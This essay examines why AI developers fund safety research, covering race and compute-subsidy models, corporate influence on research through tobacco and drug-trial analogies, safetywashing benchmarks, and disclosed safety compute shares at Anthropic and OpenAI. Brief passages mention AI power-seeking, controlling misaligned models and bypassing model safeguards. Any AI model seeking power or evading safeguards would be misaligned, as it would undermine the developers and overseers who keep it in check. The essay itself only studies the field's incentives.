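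There is also some evidence from people playing such a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that these players didn't have, but the result is a reason to worry about the developers in second and third place as well as the leader.

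### Cheaper computing can raise or lower safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replace random capability with something that firms buy. Each firm pays for computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every firm. The two are related as follows:

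performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the firm is, and α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to more compute. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A better system is no harder to make safe if θ is zero, and easier if θ is negative. Safety is defined as the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the firm avoids one.

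Suppose that chips become cheaper and a firm doubles its compute for both purposes. Its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 4 to about 2.8, and the chance drops from 80% to 74%. If θ is instead 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 and the chance to 83%. Jensen and colleagues also allow firms to change how they divide their compute, and find that, among identical firms, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

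Governments or cloud companies might instead offer cheap compute to one firm. In the model, a very large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured one can focus on safety. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A commercial developer can earn more from a better AI system even without a rival, so it might well keep focusing on performance.

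Subsidising the more cautious firm, meaning the one that expects to lose more in a disaster, can backfire. The less cautious firm may respond to falling behind by cutting its own safety, and the cautious firm may be unable to make up the difference. If the less cautious firm gets the subsidy instead, its lead reduces the pressure to cut safety, and its cautious rival won't give up much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the less cautious firm was safer under many of the values they tried, though not all.

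The result is different when firms disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If the disagreement is large enough, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the firm that thinks safety is hard. All these findings come from solving the model by computer for many sets of values, so they are patterns in the results, not proofs.

Whether cheap compute makes today's developers more or less safe therefore depends mostly on θ, for which there is no good estimate. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scale similarly with model size. This suggests that θ may be low for everyday behaviour, but it is little guide to much more capable systems. Their model also leaves out researchers, whom a company can't hire as quickly as it can buy chips.

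Its assumption that safety and performance compete for compute looks more realistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and cites the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It also adds customers as a third use of the same chips. Its reference case gives 50% of compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. At those shares, moving one percentage point from capability to safety would increase safety compute by 20% and reduce capability compute by only 2%. A developer could expand its safety research considerably without slowing down much, though it might still refuse if the race were very close.

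### Competition among deployers

Tsoy reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition by looking at the deployers that build on a developer's model. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The game has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
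2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, because a company at each stage thinks about what will happen at the next. He measures safety training by the number of examples used in it. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is:

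cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The developer supplies n training examples and the deployer adds k of its own. The power ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general examples are less useful for the deployer's particular task. The power β determines how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. If β is 0.5, a deployer needs four times as much effective training to halve its accident costs.

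Each deployer has a target for total training and tops up whatever the developer has provided. The target is higher than the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. With five deployers, fairly similar services and β at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 76% above the profit-maximising level. The target needn't be too high for society, though. In the same example, it is slightly below the best level for society once customers' benefit from cheaper services is included, even without counting any direct harm from accidents.

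The developer gains from safety only through the fees deployers pay. Each fee covers the cost of running the model plus a share of what the deployer gains by using it, and that share depends on bargaining power. Each deployer negotiates separately and takes the other deals as given.

An invented example shows how this can discourage the developer. Ten deployers each want the equivalent of 4,000 specialised training examples, which cost them $100 each. The developer can generate examples for 20 cents each, but 1 million of these are only as useful as 1,000 specialised ones (ρ is 0.5). The developer receives 40% of the deployers' gains through subscription fees. According to Tsoy's formulas, it stops at 1 million examples, and each deployer buys 3,000 specialised ones.

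The industry would save money if the developer went on to 6.25 million, which would be as useful as 2,500 specialised examples. Each deployer would then need only 1,500 of its own and would save $150,000. Together the deployers would save $1.5 million, while the developer would spend an extra $1.05 million. But the developer would collect only $600,000 of the saving, so it doesn't do the work. The deployers would be willing to pay for it together, but none of them can arrange this by negotiating separately.

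The final products are equally safe in both cases because the deployers always top up to 4,000. The developer's low spending wastes money here without causing more accidents. Low spending by the developer reduces safety only when the developer supplies so much training that the deployers add none, which can happen when there are many deployers.

A legal minimum would therefore not always increase safety. If a regulator required the developer to use 4 million examples, the deployers would buy fewer, and total safety would stay the same unless the required level exceeded the deployers' target. A minimum for the finished product would increase safety only if it was above 4,000. Neither kind of minimum reduces total safety in the model, but if it is too strict, deployers may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which would be difficult for harms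 that nobody can measure well.

The result that deployers spend a lot depends on who pays for accidents. In the basic model, deployers bear all the costs and the developer bears none directly. Tsoy also considers a liable developer. If the law only moves some of the existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Additional liability makes accidents more expensive but also leaves companies with less profit to spend on safety. Real developers can lose directly from accidents, because they sell products under their own names and their reputations can suffer.

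The basic model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more training data, and it assumes that the extra training never makes the model less useful or delays its release. Tsoy suggests that adding rival developers would lower fees without changing safety spending, but the developers in his model don't race to finish first. His model and the race models are therefore compatible. Competition can encourage a travel agency to fix its chatbot and still make the developer less willing to delay a dangerous model.

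### When safety and performance rise together

Supporters of the self-interest view can object that race models are wrong to treat safety as a sacrifice. Customers want reliable systems, and InstructGPT owed much of its usefulness to alignment research. Jensen and colleagues allow for this possibility, giving the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. If θ is low or negative, as it may be for such products, a company can compete on both performance and safety.

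This is a good reason to expect companies to spend substantially on safety, but it doesn't show that they will spend enough. Askell and colleagues' argument holds even if safety work contributes to progress, provided that beyond some point another dollar spent on safety helps the company less than a dollar spent elsewhere. Suppose the first $10 million spent on reliability brings in $30 million, and the next $10 million brings in $12 million. If $10 million of capability research would bring in $15 million, a developer with a limited budget will stop after the first $10 million of reliability work, even if the second would have prevented $50 million of harm to other people.

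Safety and usefulness can improve together when developers build a system, but conflict when they decide how it will be used. Better training may make a self-driving car both more capable and safer. Letting the car drive in cities as well as on motorways makes it more useful, but also exposes more people to its mistakes. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much an AI agent may do without asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of possible trade-offs between stronger safeguards and a system's performance or usefulness.

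The objection is stronger for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's bad advice, than for disasters too rare to affect anyone's choice of supplier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI start-ups face pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market, and that this probably pushes their care about extreme risks even further below the efficient level. A start-up that could run out of money in two years has little financial reason to fund research on an accident that might happen in ten years.

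## The case against leaving safety research to corporate money

Supporters of the distortion view object to companies choosing the questions and controlling the answers, however much the companies spend. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a fund for university and non-profit researchers, acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind have contributed significantly to safety research, but argues that developers have an incentive to prefer solutions that help their finances, to play down catastrophic risks and to overestimate how well they can control them. Outside researchers may also feel freer to say that a developer is behaving irresponsibly. The fund was seeking donations, so it had its own interest in making this case.

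### Four ways a funder can distort research

A company can distort research without faking any results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer sells an AI agent for office work and gives $10 million to outside safety researchers. Critics worry about four mechanisms:

- Choice of topic: The developer pays for studies of agents that misunderstand instructions, which annoys customers, but not for studies of whether criminals could use the agent for fraud. To show this, a critic would have to compare the proposals the developer accepted with those it turned down.
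- Control of publication: A researcher finds that the agent leaks confidential files, and the developer holds the paper back until after the product's release. Contracts, internal messages and unpublished drafts could show this.
- Dependence: A professor whose students rely on the developer's grants avoids criticising it, although nobody has asked her to. Or she does criticise it, and the developer offers her a job. The evidence would be that researchers criticise a company less after taking its money than similar researchers who never took any.
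- Safetywashing: The developer makes its model larger, the model does better on a safety test, and the developer credits its safety research. To show this, a critic would need evidence that scores rise about as much without any safety work.

Outsiders rarely see rejected proposals or unpublished drafts. They know much more about the tobacco industry than about AI because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their files.

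### Choosing convenient topics

By 1954 American tobacco companies faced published evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes had begun to fall. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies set up a research-funding committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

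Much of the research was good. The council's former scientific director described it in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written evidence for the tobacco companies in a government lawsuit. Between 1954 and 1999 the council awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 lead scientists and spent about $317 million, not adjusted for inflation. The work led to at least 6,400 publications, most in peer-reviewed journals and many in leading ones.

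But *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a comparison of tobacco and technology companies, reports that the council spent most of its money on research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. It says lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. The council preferred basic research on cancer, or studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

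In McAllister's account, by contrast, the scientific director chose the projects and closely followed the advice of a board of scientists. His figures leave out a separate group of "special projects", so the two accounts may partly describe different spending. He also pointed out that the council had spent nearly $12 million on one laboratory's experiments exposing mice to cigarette smoke. The council therefore didn't completely avoid studying the effects of smoke, but these experiments made up less than 4% of its spending.

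Peer review could not correct the council's choice of topics, because reviewers assess only the papers submitted to them. For example, a paper on how cancer cells divide could be excellent and still not help a smoker decide whether to quit.

The comparison between tobacco and AI companies has limits. Tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to sell, so honest research threatened their whole business. A developer that discovers a fault can often correct it and sell a better model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Some developers also warn in public that AI could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies denied the dangers of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves call the analogy imperfect and say they chose it partly for the gut reaction it provokes.

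The comparison with tobacco companies is closer when a fault cannot be fixed cheaply. Suppose a study might show that AI agents cannot safely work unsupervised. A developer that earns most of its money from unsupervised agents would have much the same reason not to fund the study as a tobacco company would have had not to fund research into the harms of smoking.

The evidence that developers choose convenient topics is weaker than the evidence on tobacco. The fund claims in its appeal that developers concentrate on work that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and neglect alignment theory and defences against deliberate attacks. This could be a sensible division of labour, since a theorist doesn't need a large model. It would be a problem if nobody else paid for the neglected subjects, or if company grants drew researchers away from them.

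### Influence over results and publication

The best figures on sponsored research come from medicine, where most clinical trials declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, found 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table compares the sponsored studies with the others.

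| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval is the range of plausible values for the ratio. Lundh and colleagues also examined results on harm, but only four papers covered them and the interval was too wide to be informative.

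Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, so their trials would succeed more often even if everyone were scrupulous. This doesn't so easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

Readers who checked the methods would probably not have noticed a problem. Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard signs of bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and word the conclusions. It quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calling the evidence of bias "definitive". That seems too strong, because the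 review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

The review provides less evidence about suppression. It mainly compared published studies, so it could not count those that companies had withheld, and it found no difference in whether studies reported their outcomes selectively.

The comparison applies best to AI when a developer tests its own model before release, because the developer, like a drug company, has a product to sell and prefers a particular result. It applies less well to research on a new safety method that any developer could use. The bias may also differ in size. An AI version of the review would need many cases in which paid and unpaid evaluators tested similar models on similar questions.

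Corporate funding might even bias research towards alarming results, since a large developer could gain if they led to rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. The appeal for independent funding mentions the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The result that favours the sponsor may be less obvious in an AI study than in a drug study.

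There is some direct evidence that an AI developer tried to control what its researchers wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Researchers working on certain topics, such as the effects of AI, also had to consult the company's policy and public relations teams. The documents don't show how many papers changed or whether any findings were removed. They also describe Google before the release of ChatGPT, when AI brought in much less money.

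A company can promise not to interfere. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that independent academics would study social media's role in elections and that Facebook would have no prior control over what they published.

A developer can have a good reason to delay publishing safety research. If a researcher finds a way round a model's safeguards, publishing it before the developer has fixed the fault could help criminals. The case for calling a delay suppression would be stronger if the developer held back embarrassing papers longer than flattering ones with similar risks, or kept delaying a paper after fixing the fault.

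### Researchers who depend on the money

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how many academics had taken money from technology companies. They examined the web pages and CVs of 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and counted those who had ever received an award or grant from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known cases |
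|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

These figures show that company money was common, but not that companies targeted their critics. Researchers who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have received company money than AI researchers in general. Abdalla and Abdalla also report that 97% of ethics researchers had some financial tie to the companies, but this includes student fellowships and internships that may have ended years before. They found that ten of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had at least one author with such a tie.

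The study doesn't measure how the money affected the research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove an intention to influence academics, but argue that funding would distort research even without one. Testing this claim would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers wrote, or what the same people wrote before and after their first grant. Companies do seem to accept the general argument when it serves their interests. When a group criticised Google, the company questioned the group's work on the grounds that Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, had funded it.

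Taking money doesn't necessarily change what a researcher believes. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed scientists with grants from the tobacco council for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry* (1991). According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. The companies didn't need to change these scientists' minds, because they could ignore their opinions and still point to the grants.

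Dependence may affect what people say in public more than what they believe. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco withdrew its support from a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Such a punishment could also make other universities more careful without the company threatening them. In AI, the hope of a job could have a similar effect, since a young researcher may not want to offend the few companies that train the most powerful models.

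### Reputation and safetywashing

Tobacco companies used research to improve their reputation from the start. Their "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" appeared in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health. At a congressional hearing forty years later, Representative Henry Waxman criticised the plan for the industry research committee's first public statement because it called for a statement "designed to reassure the public". The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that James Glenn, the head of the industry's research council, denied that the council was biased. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing conflicts of interest*, argues that the companies deliberately gave academics conflicts of interest to create a scientific controversy. The grants were also useful in court, where jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities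 and medical schools that had received them.

Critics have made a milder complaint about the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to develop good practice. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left after finding no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. This is one former member's judgement, but the partnership could have helped the companies look responsible without changing their attitudes.

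A developer can also mislead people with a real improvement in a safety score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests, known as benchmarks, measured anything different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that they were exactly reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

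| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33% |
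| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another by about 68% on average. A developer could therefore expect a more capable model to do better on TruthfulQA even if it had done no research on truthfulness. More capable models generally did worse on the sycophancy test, so better results there would be stronger evidence of successful safety work.

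The scores might rise with capability because rich developers both train larger models and spend more on alignment. Ren and colleagues partly address this objection by testing base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation with capability was still 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench.

A more capable model may well make fewer dangerous mistakes, and people are better off if it repeats fewer falsehoods. But when a safety score correlates highly with capability, a better score is poor evidence that the developer's safety budget achieved anything. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind reporting results on part of a bias test as a measure of safety. The test's creators had included that part only as a comparison, and its correlation with capability was 77%.

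The correlations come from old models and may not hold for current ones, though researchers could repeat the method. Ren and colleagues' study also doesn't show that companies set out to deceive anyone. Academics and charities use the same benchmarks and can make the same mistake, so independent funding alone wouldn't prevent this kind of safetywashing.

### Doing without the companies

Some safety research needs access to the strongest models, which only developers can provide. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written when OpenAI was known for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, argues for staying on good terms with developers. According to the post, developers' safety teams do good work, are well funded and can use the latest models, and researchers might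 lose all this if they turned against the companies. The post also argues that a campaign to shame developers would mostly hurt the ones that took safety seriously, and so help less careful rivals.

This is a reasonable argument for cooperation, but it also shows the problem with dependence. A researcher who keeps quiet for fear of losing access is doing what the critics predict, even if that is the best choice available.

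Supporters of corporate funding can also reply that philanthropy is small and partly tied to fortunes made in AI, so refusing company money may mean less research. Suppose companies pay for 40 projects a year and charities pay for 10. Even if 15 of the companies' projects are useful only to their sponsors, refusing the money would lose 25 good ones.

However, a count of projects doesn't show how companies use them. If the 40 projects helped persuade a government that it needn't require independent tests, the public could be worse off than with no company research. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* blames the tobacco industry's disinformation for significant delays in dealing with the harm from smoking. A legal settlement in 1998 required the tobacco companies to dissolve their research council, and a court later banned them from recreating it.

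The danger is greater when a company claims that its own model is safe than when it pays for a new safety method and publishes it. Other people can test whether a published method works, but they can't so easily check a claim about a model when the developer controls access to it. Independent money would therefore probably do most good if it paid for tests of developers' products, and for studies that might show that a product shouldn't be on sale.

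Abdalla and Abdalla favour eliminating or severely restricting financial ties between companies and academics. They also want laws requiring companies to open their systems to researchers without such ties. Those laws could solve the problem of access, but someone else would still have to pay the researchers.

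## How much AI developers spend on their own safety research

If safety research pays, as the self-interest view holds, developers should be spending a good deal on it. This is hard to check because no leading developer publishes a safety budget, and even Anthropic's draft prospectus, as seen by Reuters, didn't contain one. Outsiders must rely on a few statements about computing power, counts of published papers and the judgements of expert panels.

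### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | What it could show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How much chip time goes to safety experiments | Research that needs people more than chips |
| Staff | How many people work on safety | Engineers who do safety work as part of another job |
| Publications | Which topics a company studies | Secret work, and the difference between a short post and a year's research |
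| Money | The full cost of chips, pay and data | Nothing in principle, but developers don't report it |

Converting one of these measures into another requires more information. In an invented example, a developer spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers' pay. If 6% of the computing and 15% of the pay go to safety, the total is $780 million, or 7.8% of the research budget. With the same share of computing but only 3% of the pay, the total is $540 million, or 5.4%. Estimates that multiply safety's share of computing by a company's whole budget are therefore guesses, as are round figures for the industry's safety spending given without a method.

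Projects that serve both safety and capability are harder to classify. RLHF, for example, began as alignment research and ended up in OpenAI's products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Suppose a developer's researchers use 1,000 hours of chip time: 60 on work that helps only safety, 140 on work that helps both, and 800 on capability. The developer could truthfully report a safety share of 6%, 13% or 20%, depending on whether it counted none, half or all of the mixed work.

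Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count all the mixed work as capability. They want auditors to be able to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, so the rule has to stop companies from improving their models under the heading of safety. But it understates how much safety research a company does. For example, it would leave out InstructGPT entirely.

### Anthropic's week in July

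The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability as examples of this work. (Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.)

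Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule seems looser than Dean and Larsen's, because a project that mostly helped safety could presumably count as safety research even if it also made the model slightly more capable.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes the computing used to serve customers. Dean and Larsen illustrate why this matters with an invented disclosure, in which a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, 21% for customers and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, with 7% idle. If the "other research" is all safety work, the company could say that safety gets 6% of its research computing, 4% of its total computing, or 8% of the total if it includes the classifiers.

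Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, but journalists disagree about what it measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research, which AI largely carries out itself, and Soni and Infobae interpret it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven work used 12% of all research computing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes 6% to 12% going to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic reported its monitoring of AI agents separately.

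Business Today's interpretation has the most support. If it is right, safety made up less than 6% of the rest of Anthropic's research. For instance, if AI-driven work used a quarter of the research computing, safety must have made up 4% of the other three-quarters for the average to be 6%.

One week is a small sample, since a large training run or a round of tests before a release could change the share considerably the next week. Some safety research also depends more on expert staff than on chips, as Anthropic pointed out, so the share of computing may understate the company's effort.

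Anthropic itself classified the work, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Computing power should suit this kind of check because, according to the company, it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Dean and Larsen describe how an audit could work:

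1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For research jobs, the log includes the person responsible, the code and the data.
2. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They think further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. This would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research, but it might not be enough to measure safety research, because an error of six percentage points would be as large as the share Anthropic reported.

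Anthropic's figure is lower than some researchers have assumed. The reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* implies that safety gets about 9% of research computing. Anthropic still seems to fund a meaningful amount of safety research, as the self-interest view predicts. But it could fund more without slowing down much, like the developer in that reference case. Whether it should depends on what the extra research would achieve, which the figures don't show.

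### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said that over those four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

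The words "to date" could make the promise much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, so that the promise was worth 20 units. If the company then used 100 units in the first year and three times as much in each following year, it would use 4,000 units over the four years. It could keep its promise by giving the team 0.5% of that total. (These numbers are invented, but developers' computing has grown quickly enough for the difference to matter.)

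Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. It also reported that the company never made clear whether the team should expect an equal amount each year or most of it near the end. Fortune relied on about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. Some of them may have had grievances, but their account fits Leike's public statement.

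In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version might require far more computing, because it doesn't limit the 20% to computing secured by July 2023. But it may be easier to meet, since safety efforts could include product filters and misuse checks as well as research on controlling future systems.

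The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the computing late in that period. It hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check either version of the promise. In September 2026 it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, according to Soni, but such reports don't cover spending. Comparing 20% with 6% doesn't show that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic, because OpenAI's figure is a promise with a loose definition of safety and Anthropic's is an estimate of what it did in one week under a fairly strict definition.

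### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of these companies has published a figure comparable to Anthropic's, either for its safety budget or for the share of its computing used for safety. No consistent count of their safety staff exists either. Google, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, so any safety budget they published might include account security or the removal of harmful posts.

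Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each use for research, training and running models, but it doesn't separate out safety. Applying Anthropic's 6% to the other developers' totals would be guesswork, because they may spend more than Anthropic or much less.

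### What developers publish

Publications give a better idea of what developers study than of how much they spend. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers on "safe AI development" published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The term means ways to build systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of accidents or misuse.

The researchers read the three companies' websites and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. After checking the results by hand, they had 80 papers. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices.

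| Topic | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Understand a model's internal reasoning | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Find dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
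| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misbehaving models to test safety methods on | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
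| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

The largest category is the one with the clearest commercial use, as one would expect on the self-interest view. Delaney and colleagues say that RLHF and a related method in which AI supplies the feedback already helped stop chatbots from offending users, but debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, was at too early a stage to improve current products.

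Interpretability was the second-largest category, although Delaney and colleagues thought universities might be particularly well suited to it because it doesn't require the largest models. The companies were therefore also working on problems that didn't need their special resources.

These counts leave out research the companies did not publish. A company might withhold a method that makes its models both safer and more capable, because publishing it would help rivals. It might also withhold a defence that criminals could learn to evade. Research that improves both safety and capability may also be missing from measures of the computing used for safety research, because the company may count that computing as capability work.

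A later count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), examined trends over time at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It used the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts going back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts going back to 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety estimate to a yes or no, then fitted a trend for each company.

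Anthropic's safety share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023. But a company's safety share can fall even if it does as much safety research as before. If it publishes 10 safety posts every year while its other posts increase from 10 to 30, the share falls from 50% to 25%. The author accepts that Anthropic's capability teams may just have started posting more.

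The method is also too rough for ranking the companies. A project's title may not show that it serves both safety and capability, and rounding the estimates hides doubtful cases. DeepMind's list contains research papers, while the other two contain blog posts, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The author also reports that safety researchers they know at DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but if true, DeepMind's published share may partly reflect what the company lets its researchers release.

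### Which topics companies neglect

Delaney and colleagues predicted which gaps would last by considering three reasons for a company to fund a topic. The research might improve its reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Interpretability, for example, could help with compliance if governments required companies to explain decisions made by AI. The study left out the values of founders and employees, because it was unclear which topics those values would favour and because companies might become more driven by profit.

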